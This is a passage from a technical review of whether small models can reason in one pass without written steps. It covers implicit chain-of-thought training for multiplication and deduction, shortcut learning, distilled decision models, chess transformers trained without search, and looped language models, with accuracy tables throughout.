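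*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced an earlier method with a simpler one that gradually removes the written steps during training. For 12 × 34, the training text first contains the whole calculation, 48 + 360, before the answer 408. Once the model can write all of this, the researchers delete the first token of the calculation and train the model to produce the rest. They then delete the second token, and so on, until the answer comes directly after the question. For seven-digit numbers, they removed eight tokens after each pass through the training data. Removing 16 at a time worked less well, as did removing tokens from the end of the calculation instead of the start.

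The table gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy after training on about 808,000 examples for each length.

| Digits in each factor | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

For nine-digit numbers, the written calculation is 246 tokens long, and leaving it out made the model 11 times faster. The model did better at nine digits than at five or seven, so the 5% shortfall in accuracy at those lengths probably comes from random variation between training runs. At 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer do the whole calculation internally. When it wrote out part of the calculation, it still got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out everything.

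Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, where the steps vary from problem to problem. The last column shows what share of the benefit from writing steps the model kept after it stopped writing them.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
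| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Mistral's 51% is a good score for a 7B model that writes no steps, and more than twice what Kurtulush's two small models scored. However, more than half of that difference could come from ordinary training on this kind of problem, since Mistral reached 38% when its training included no steps.

Phi-3 hardly benefited from this training, although it was very good at solving the problems with written steps. The GPT-2 models solve fewer than half of the problems even with written steps, probably the easy ones that need little computation. Phi-3 also solves many harder ones, and these may be the problems whose steps can't be compressed into a single pass. The training may also have gone badly for Phi-3, since Mistral did much better.

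### What ordinary training misses

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigates why ordinary training fails, using the smallest transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through gradual removal. The model has two layers, each with four attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to read from. After gradual removal, it got every product right. When trained on answers alone, the same model got less than 1% right, as did a 12-layer model.

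In the successful model, each attention head in the first layer reads one digit from each factor, which is enough to form a partial product. Different heads do this at different positions, so the first layer leaves partial products spread along the input. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the partial products that digit depends on. This method is shallow and parallel, as expected for a task in TC⁰.

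The model trained on answers alone never learns this method. It quickly learns the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learns the four in between, even though all the remaining error comes from them. A likely reason is that computing only some of the partial products behind a middle digit barely improves the prediction, so training can't build up the method in small steps. For example, a model that has computed three of the ten partial products behind the thousands digit can't predict that digit much better than a model that has computed none.

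Bai and colleagues tested this diagnosis by adding a second training target. At each digit of the answer, the model's internal state also had to predict the running total $s_k + r_{k-1}$, which is 66 for the thousands digit of 1234 × 5678. With this target the model learned multiplication perfectly, without any written steps in its training data.

The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on lists of permutations also learned nothing from final answers alone, and needed the running products as targets. In both cases the model had enough layers but lacked training on the intermediate results. Such training requires knowing those results, which is easy for multiplication but hard for most business decisions.

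Using a larger model also helps, but less efficiently. Deng and colleagues cite results for MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic. Without written steps, its 2-billion-parameter version correctly answered 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit multiplication problems. It made more mistakes than GPT-2 Small did after gradual removal of the steps, despite having 17 times as many parameters.

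*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for neural networks only because numbers are written as a row of digits. If the partial products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it by applying the same local rule repeatedly. The argument is fair for multiplication but less useful for language models, which receive their input as a row of tokens. A developer who can rearrange the digits into a grid could also call a calculator instead.

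### If-then rules and the number of layers

Multiplication always uses the same steps in the same arrangement, but in logical deduction the model also has to work out which steps apply. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) tests small transformers on this kind of problem. Each model gets a list of facts, a list of if-then rules and a statement, and has to decide whether the statement follows. Suppose A is a fact and the rules are "if A then B" and "if A and B then C". The first round of deduction gives B and the second gives C, so C has depth 2. The rules come in random order. The answer is yes half the time, so guessing scores 50%.

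The training problems had at most 30 statements and a depth of at most 6. The model learned both to answer each problem directly and to write out the deduction, and it had no access to the written deduction when answering directly. Vompa and Tammet also added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. Without these, a model can score well by counting rules, since problems with more rules tend to have the answer yes. The basic model has 8 layers and about 2.2 million parameters, and a 128-layer version would have roughly 35 million.

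The table gives accuracy on problems with up to 30 statements from a generator that the models had not trained on.

| Layers | Depth up to 6, direct | Depth up to 6, written | Depth 7–12, direct | Depth 7–12, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

At the deduction depths seen in training, a model with enough layers answers as well directly as it does when it writes out its steps. The model needed 48 layers on this set, or eight for each round of deduction, to keep the gap between the two below one percentage point at every depth. On problems like those in training, 16 layers were enough. Adding attention heads instead of layers didn't close the gap.

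The extra layers helped only when the models also practised writing the deductions. Without that practice, the 8-layer model scored 65.6% on the problems up to depth 6, and the 32-layer model scored 61.6%. A model could presumably have enough layers to solve a problem and still not learn to use them.

On problems deeper than those in training, accuracy falls much faster when the model answers directly than when it writes out its steps, because a single pass can't add layers when a problem needs more rounds. But on the largest and deepest problems from the training generator, the 128-layer model got 88.9% right answering directly and 81.0% right writing out its steps, perhaps because a long written deduction gives it more chances to make a mistake.

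Vompa and Tammet also looked at which layer the 8-layer model settled on its answer in. When every rule had one condition, the number of layers it needed was only about log₂ of the problem's depth. This fits the pairing method for permutations, since "if A then B" and "if B then C" combine into "if A then C". When every rule had three conditions, the model needed at least as many layers as there were rounds. Combining such rules produces rules with more and more conditions, which soon become too large for the model to keep track of. Many real policies and contracts have rules with several conditions, so a fast model probably has to go through them round by round.

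Vompa and Tammet tested open general-purpose models with about 30 billion parameters on problems up to depth 6. On one of the two problem sets, the models' direct answers were no better than guessing from depth 2 onwards. Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters scored over 90% on both sets when it wrote out its steps. As with the lists of permutations, a model with a few million parameters and the right training can do in one pass what models thousands of times larger couldn't.

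### Shortcuts that depend on the order of the premises

A trained model can also get the right answers by a method that only works on some problems. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of additions and subtractions, such as

$$m = 16 - 5, \qquad z = m - 11, \qquad b = z + 22, \qquad b = {?}$$

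The model had to answer immediately. (The real task keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so that every number is a single token.)

When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model learned to work through them step by step. It solved every problem at the trained lengths of one to five steps, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin and colleagues changed individual numbers and traced the effects through the layers. They found each intermediate result at the end of its own equation, in a later layer than the previous result. When they prevented the model from attending to earlier equations, it failed completely.

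Accuracy dropped sharply when the order of the equations varied. The model had learned to ignore the variables and add up the numbers with their signs. In the example this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the second equation becomes *z* = 11 − *m*, the answer is still 22 because *m* is 11, but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. The shortcut works whenever no equation subtracts a variable. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in the leading large models of the time, which suggests that those models, too, were partly adding up signed numbers.

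They conclude that implicit reasoning in transformers relies on shortcuts. That seems too strong, because Vompa and Tammet's models handled rules in random order. Vompa and Tammet's set-up differs in ways that probably matter. Their models learned from written deductions, trained on paired problems that penalized shortcuts, and could relate every part of a problem to every other part, whereas GPT-2 reads each equation without access to later ones. Their task is also easier in one respect, since a statement is either proved or not, while a variable can have any of 23 values. Varying the order makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this.

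### Do small models follow 128 steps at once?

A recent result seems to contradict all this. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of if-then rules about meaningless names. In each chain, the first thing implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on for up to 128 steps. The model is told that the first thing is true and must decide whether the last is too. Five small instruction-tuned models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer, answered all 20 of the longest chains correctly.

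These models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 steps, so they answered more or less directly. This is possible in theory because rules with one condition can be combined in pairs, so 128 steps take only seven rounds. But the correct answer was "True" for every chain, so a model that always answers "True" would get a perfect score without using the rules.

Other results from the same study suggest that something like this happened. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons in writing and had thousands of tokens available, got only 70% of the longest chains right, while Llama 3.1 8B got 100% and wrote almost nothing. That would be strange if the task required 128 deductions, but it would make sense if models answer "True" when they don't check.

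Islam and colleagues also added a rule that contradicts a step in the middle of a five-step chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All five small instruction-tuned models scored zero, usually because they still answered "True". The prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflict, which weakens this evidence. The small models that reason in writing mostly scored between 43% and 73%.

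The prompt had some effect on the models' answers, so they weren't simply outputting "True" every time. With 32 irrelevant rules mixed into a four-step chain, Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90%. But the test has no chains with a missing link, which would look almost the same and have a different answer. Vompa and Tammet's problems include many statements that don't follow, and on those even 30B models did no better than chance after two rounds. Until someone tests broken chains, the 128-step result is no evidence that small models can reason through 128 steps in one pass.

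### Teaching a model its own conclusions

All these experiments use artificial tasks with known steps. For everyday decisions, nobody can list the intermediate results, but a model that can reason in writing can supply its own conclusions. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such conclusions to build two open decision models, SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B, from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B.

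For each training question, the original model writes two chains of thought. At the end of each, the trainer adds the words "The correct answer is (" and reads off the probabilities of the option letters. The average of the two readings is the target. The same model then sees only the question, and training adjusts it until its immediate probabilities for the letters match the target. For questions where the model picks an option, the quantity to minimize is

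$$H(\bar q,\, p_\theta) + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $\bar q$ is the target, $p_\theta$ the immediate answer of the model in training and $p_0$ the immediate answer of the original model. The first term pulls the model towards its own later conclusions. The second, with a small weight *κ*, keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. The method needs no correct answers, only questions with options, and the 27B model trained on 39,279 of them.

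Duan and colleagues tested the results on 10,938 questions from 36 existing datasets.

| | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking off | 61.4% | 73.8% |
| Original model, thinking on | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| SII-Decision, one pass | 71.9% | 79.2% |

By these totals, a single pass now does as well as thinking did. The models take about 59 and 112 milliseconds per question. But the first row overstates the improvement, because the models there had to write out a probability for every option. Reading the untrained 27B model's letter probabilities directly already came within a few points of Jev, which scored 78.4%. On newly written questions, training improved on that simpler method by about seven points.

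The totals also combine tasks with very different results. SII-Decision-27B kept most of the gain from thinking on sorting requests by intent, recognising emotions and spotting harmful requests. It kept a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Thinking raises Qwen3.8-27B's GPQA score from 46.5% to 80.3%, so the single pass gets at most about eight of those 34 points. Medical exam questions fall in between, with the 4B model keeping 61% of the gain over its score with thinking off and the 27B model keeping 51%.

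Duan and colleagues explain this by what models use written reasoning for. For intents and emotions, the models mostly use it to weigh the evidence for each option, and the result fits into a single set of probabilities. For GPQA, they use it to compute intermediate results that later steps need. The paper's arithmetic test is an example of the second use. The models had to divide two numbers and pick the nearest whole number, and every quotient lay close to the boundary between two whole numbers. With thinking off, Qwen3.8-27B came within one of the right answer 99% of the time but gave the right answer only 53% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between the two candidates. With thinking on, it was right 98% of the time.

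The method can't teach a model anything that its own reasoning gets wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3.8-27B does much worse than Jev even with thinking on, and the training lowered its accuracy further. Adding questions stopped helping after about 39,000, partly because the questions the model wrote for itself were too easy.

Other developers train in similar ways and run into similar limits. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a decision model distilled from reasoning models, which fell well short of written reasoning on *SO-Arena*'s hard mathematics tier. *Large Decision Models* (2026) describes training on tasks that a model generates for itself, but uncertain cases still go to a model that reasons in writing. Rastogi found that models already good at written reasoning had no advantage in a single pass, so starting from one doesn't replace this training.

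### Which steps fit into the weights

A small model can be trained to carry out a procedure in a single pass if the procedure is the same for every problem, the trainer can supply the intermediate results, and the model has enough layers. This works for nine-digit multiplication and six rounds of deduction, which need surprisingly few parameters. A model can also learn to weigh evidence for a handful of options well in a single pass, even when nobody can say what the intermediate results are, because it can look at all the evidence in parallel. Many routine business decisions probably involve this kind of weighing.

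A science or competition problem usually needs its own sequence of steps, so there is no single procedure for a model to learn. StartLux Instant recovered only about a quarter of the loss in mathematics, SII-Decision did about as badly on GPQA, and Phi-3 did worse on GSM8K. Larger models and better data may raise these figures, but nothing so far suggests that single-pass answers will match written reasoning. Small networks do play chess well after training on the results of a search program, but chess positions all follow the same rules.

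Some models only appear to do the steps internally. A model that adds signed numbers or outputs "True" by default gets the same score as one that does the steps if the test has no problems on which these shortcuts fail. Before relying on a fast model, developers can check for shortcuts by removing one link from a chain, changing *m* − 11 to 11 − *m*, shuffling the premises, or adding two more steps than the training problems had. If accuracy drops sharply under the first three changes, the model was using a shortcut. If it drops only when the problems get longer, the model may well be doing the steps but have too few layers to finish them, and a version that repeats its layers might solve longer problems.

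## Chess played in one pass without search

People play chess by thinking ahead: if the knight takes the pawn, the bishop takes back, and then the rook can give check. Chess programs do the same on a huge scale. Stockfish, the leading program, works through very large numbers of move sequences and scores the positions they lead to, a process called search. Yet transformers with fewer than 300 million parameters can play at master level without any search. This is the strongest case for single-pass skill on a task that people solve by thinking ahead. (These networks aren't language models. Their input is a chess position, and their output is a move or a score.)

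Elo ratings measure playing strength. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points means scoring about 91%. Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable.

### Learning from a search engine's scores

The best-known experiment is from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which used 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. The team used Stockfish to score every position, and every legal move in each position, by the estimated chance of winning, spending 50 milliseconds on each score. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The team then sorted the scores into 128 bins,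 so that a network could predict the bin the way a language model predicts a token.

The researchers compared three things a network could learn to predict. The last column comes from a smaller version of the experiment, which used a 9-million-parameter network and a tenth of the games.

| Target | The network predicts | Runs per move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | the chance of winning after a given move | one per legal move | 83.3% |
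| State value | the chance of winning from a given position | one per legal move | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | Stockfish's best move | one | 65.7% |

Only behavioural cloning gives a single-pass answer in the strict sense. With the other two methods, the software runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and picks the move with the best result. The runs can happen in parallel, so they add almost no serial depth, but they amount to a search one move deep.

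Behavioural cloning had far less training data, since each position has only one best move but about 30 scored moves. Even with equal numbers of training examples, though, it rated about 250 points below the other two. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is because it learns only which move is best, not how good the others are.

### How strong the networks are

The main networks predict action values. The table also includes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. Its network can choose a move in a single pass, without search.

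| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, one pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The teacher, in the last row, is rated 412 Elo points above the best student model, which would be expected to score about 8.5% against it. Search adds even more to Leela's rating, 566 points. Memorized positions can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.3% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data.

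In fast games against people on Lichess, the 270M network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. One possible reason is that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and this network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. To limit that problem, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves when it was winning overwhelmingly, so the 2895 rating partly reflects Stockfish's choices. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, but "master" seems a fair description.

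### Stronger play from a strict single pass

Later work mostly removed the need for one run per legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a 191M network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network learned to predict how much of the search went into each move. Choosing each move in one pass, it reached a rating of 2374, while the 270M network reached 2299 using about 56 times as much computation. Part of its advantage comes from a design fitted to chess, with one token per square and attention that adapts to how the pieces move. When it evaluates every legal move instead, its rating rises to 2466.

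Search still makes chess networks play much better. Leela, using Chessformer networks, beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments, but only with search on. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that ChessLFM, a weaker network with 231 million parameters, gains about 310 points from a short search that takes 30 times as long per move.

Miłosz and colleagues give the clearest breakdown by difficulty. They tested Leela's released Chessformer network on forced mates, in which the winning side can deliver checkmate whatever the opponent does.

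| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in full | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

On a general set of 100,000 puzzles, the network solved 93.9%. On puzzles with a difficulty rating of at least 2400, it solved 60.0%.

The network runs again before each move, so to solve a mate in five it has to find the first move of a mate in five, then the first move of a mate in four, and so on. A solved mate in five therefore doesn't prove that it worked out all five moves in one pass. If the positions left after the first move are about as hard as the mate-in-four puzzles, dividing the solve rate for mates in five (58.0%) by the rate for mates in four (77.2%) suggests that the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time.

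Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, it solved 68% of the hardest ones but lost about 258 rating points. Further training through games against itself raised its score on mate-in-four puzzles to about 81%, but its rating by at most 17 points.

### Paying for search in advance

In amortised search, the search is done once, before training, and the network learns to approximate its results so that it can choose many later moves without searching. On Ruoss and colleagues' hardware, the 270M network took 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took 1.5 seconds. At those speeds, the network would have to choose about 520 million moves to make up for the time Stockfish spent producing the training scores, not counting the time spent training the network.

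Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules never change, and a position fits into 77 tokens. A program can score any position far better than the network can. There are also hundreds of millions of positions to score. Performance suffers when any of this is missing:

- **A fixed domain.** In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes the 270M network as dropping from a rating of 2750 to near amateur level in this variant.
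- **Enough data.** With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning that they fitted their training positions at the expense of new ones.
- **A strong teacher.** Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the search mattered far more than the kind of network guiding it. Past some point a better teacher stops helping, though. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per score did nothing for the 9M network's puzzle accuracy.

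Stockfish's scores are estimates, but they are much closer to exact answers than anything available for most business decisions. For example, no program can simulate how a support ticket would turn out and determine which department should have received it.

Two failures of Ruoss and colleagues' network come from missing information rather than the limits of a single pass. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current board, so it can't detect repetition. Chessformer's input includes seven earlier positions, which should make repetition easier to avoid. The second failure occurs because the scoring counts every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore get the same score, and the network can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. In long forced sequences, however, the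 network has all the information it needs and still misses the move.

### Bongard and learning from consequences

Bongard, the open decision model that Ding and colleagues released in September 2026, extends the idea from one game to many kinds of situation. It has 7.09 billion trainable parameters in two stacks of 34 layers. The first stack reads the evidence. The second reads the question and its options and draws on the output of the first, so information can pass through up to 68 layers before the model answers. Its training has three stages:

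1. In supervised training, the model learns from 27 million judgments about text, tables, code, screens and images. Many of the answers come from programs that can solve the problem exactly.
2. In the second stage, the model learns to represent related inputs similarly, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, or a situation with a planned action and the situation that follows. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9%. Part of this gain may come simply from more training and more varied wording.
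3. In the third stage, the model learns from the consequences of actions in 29 simulated environments.

The third stage is the closest to amortised search. From a given situation, the software tries every legal action. For some environments, an exact solver then works out what follows. For others, the software plays the situation out many times under a stated policy, in what are called rollouts, and counts how often each outcome occurs. If $p_k$ is the resulting probability of outcome *k* and $q_k$ is the model's, training minimizes

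$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If an action leads to a win in 70 of 100 rollouts, the best answer is therefore 0.7. A reward for simply naming the right outcome would push the model towards answering "win" with certainty.

Ding and colleagues tracked this stage with a fixed panel of 16,992 questions about 1,953 situations. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. The situations come from the model's own training environments, which include games, grid worlds, business simulators, computer-use tasks and generated problems with checkable answers. The rise therefore shows that the model learned to judge consequences in familiar kinds of situation, and even there it got more than a third of the questions wrong. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't directly tested this in unseen environments. They also give no guessing baseline for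 the panel, so it's hard to say what share of the questions the model can solve without guessing.

Scores also rose on question sets that the third stage didn't train on, in one case from 45.2% to 73.9%. But this stage began with 8.5 hours of supervised training, which included extra decision questions, followed by only 2.5 hours on the simulated environments. Much of the improvement may have come from the supervised training.

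### Look-ahead or recognition?

The chess network may be reasoning without writing down any steps. It may instead be recognizing patterns it learned from good moves that Stockfish's search had already identified.

There is evidence that a chess network can look ahead within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested a Leela network by replacing its internal state at one square with the state from a slightly altered board. Replacing the state at the square where the player's following move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move much more than doing so at most other squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The seventh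 was only faintly readable and seems to be near the limit. The network also represented alternative lines of play. Interfering with one line often made the network choose the other, which is hard to explain if it only matches whole positions to good moves.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a later Leela network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel, which suits a single pass. The same network can miss something trivial. In one position, it gave a probability of only 28.8% to a move that checkmates immediately and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

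In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) offer a possible explanation for such lapses. They read off the move that a 15-layer Leela network would choose after each layer, and found thousands of puzzles where the right move ranked first in a middle layer but was later replaced by a quieter one. Look-ahead still worked in these cases. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. Steering the internal state away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Some of these recoveries may not reflect better calculation, because 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and a general push towards aggressive moves would solve some of them anyway.

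Results on unfamiliar boards mostly support the recognition reading. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270M-parameter network only on boards without extra pieces, such as a third queen. It chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on normal boards and 30% of the time on boards with extra pieces. With up to 15 white knights, it still made legal moves 90% of the time but found the top move only 2% of the time. However, it solved 55% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, close to its 59% on ordinary puzzles.

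Both readings are probably partly right. The network looks a few moves ahead, but what it has learned about ordinary chess determines which lines it considers and can override the result. A search program can search longer in a harder position, while the network always has the same number of layers. Adding layers doesn't always help. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of small networks without changing the number of parameters, puzzle accuracy stopped improving at 16 layers.

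The evidence that Bongard looks ahead is much weaker. After the second training stage, its internal state for a situation and an action matched the correct next situation 35% of the time, up from 4%, so it predicts some consequences one step ahead. In Othello, with software supplying facts about each legal move, the finished model won 24 of 32 games against an opponent that took the best immediate move. It won 4 of 32 against one that looked two moves ahead and judged positions better.

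## Small models that repeat their layers before answering

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, can send its input through some of its layers more than once before it answers, unlike the chess networks. Each pass uses the same parameters, so the model gets deeper without getting bigger, and it writes nothing between passes. Looped models therefore help show whether small models that fail without a chain of thought need to write their steps down or only need to run for longer.

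### How the loop works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers that read the input (*P*), a core of four layers that repeats (*R*), and two layers that produce the output (*C*). For an input *x* and *r* loops, the model computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r),$$

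where $s_0$ is random noise and *p* is the probabilities for the next token. The core receives *e* again on every loop, because otherwise the result would depend on the starting noise and not on the question. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

With *r* loops, the input passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers. One loop gives 8 layers and 32 loops give 132, nearly four times as many as Gemma 3 4B has. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the network has another 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table. With 32 loops, each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 ≈ 50 billion parameters.

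For a 100-token question, a model with the same eight layers and no loop could reach a similar serial depth by writing 16 tokens before its answer, since 17 passes through eight layers make 136 layers in sequence. Processing those 116 tokens takes about 350 billion multiplications, at 3 billion per token. Looping takes about 5 trillion, or 14 times as many, because every token of the question goes through the loop, at 50 billion per token. But most of this arithmetic happens in parallel, and each step of the loop passes on much more information, since the looped state has 5,280 numbers for every input token, while a written token is one choice from a vocabulary of 65,536.

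### Is it still a single pass?

A looped model still answers in a single pass if it writes nothing before the answer, since the input goes in once and the answer comes from one set of probabilities. But its number of layers no longer indicates its serial depth, so a score means little without the number of loops.

The formal limit on models with a fixed number of passes also applies to models with a fixed number of loops. He and colleagues show that their argument still holds when each step passes a list of numbers to the next instead of a token. The extra information may reduce the number of steps a task takes, but for a task like multiplying permutations in A₅, the number of loops would still have to increase with the number of permutations.

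In practice, any task whose steps combine in pairs falls well within this limit. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 132 layers are enough for lists of about two billion permutations. If a task instead needs three or four layers for each step, 132 layers would cover only about 40 steps.

A looped model can also avoid the limit by looping more often on longer inputs. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a single repeated layer can decide whether a path connects two points in a network, using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the longest distance. But the layer's width must be twice the number of points, and each position must be able to read later ones, which ordinary language models don't allow.

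### Scores with few loops and many

Geiping and colleagues' model answered these multiple-choice questions without writing. Guessing scores about 25% on both sets.

| Loops | Layers passed | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 31.4% |

The first row makes looping look more helpful than it is, because the model rarely ran with a single loop in training. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always ran its core only once. After 180 billion training tokens each, that version scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy and the looped model scored 53.6% with 32 loops.

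Even with 32 loops, the model barely beats guessing on MMLU, which depends heavily on remembered facts. On a separate science test, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. We would expect this from a model that can use facts but hasn't stored many.

Zhu and colleagues trained two stronger looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack four times, so each token passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. The models answered immediately for the MMLU scores below. The AIME scores come from versions that also write a chain of thought and run the loops again for every token.

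| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | AIME 2025, 1.4B | AIME 2025, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 25.0% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 38.0% | 24.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and scores fall when the models loop more times than they did in training, so a developer can't just add loops for a harder question.

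Zhu and colleagues also ran a stricter test of reasoning without writing out steps. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as (3 × 5) + 9 and immediately give the remainder after dividing the result by 23. The columns show each model's accuracy on the longest expressions it trained on.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, no loop | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
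| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 12 layers, no loop | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping three layers four times worked far better than using them once. It also did better than twelve separate layers, which have the same serial depth and four times as many parameters in the stack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model has to learn a repeated operation only once, while an ordinary model must learn it in each layer that needs it. The training budget was fixed, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

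Small models that memorized invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping, but looped models needed fewer training examples to learn three-hop questions about invented people. Looping may avoid the late lookups that Biran and colleagues found in ordinary models, because the layer that holds the second fact runs again.

### Comparisons on the same training data

Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size, but those models learned from different data, and not all of Ouro's scores have been reproduced. Their paper reports 45.5% on GPQA for the 1.4B reasoning model. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) retested it on GPQA Diamond and reports 25.6%, about what guessing would give. The two papers used different set-ups, but Qwen3.5-2B, an ordinary model, scored 53.0% in the same retest.

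Marchenko and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They trained a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and two ordinary models on the same 310 billion tokens. One ordinary model has 24 layers, like the looped model. The other has 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, so it does as much computing per token as the looped model does with three loops.

| Test | Ordinary 1.4B | Looped, 1 loop | Looped, 3 loops | Looped, 4 loops | Ordinary 3.9B |
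|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.2 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
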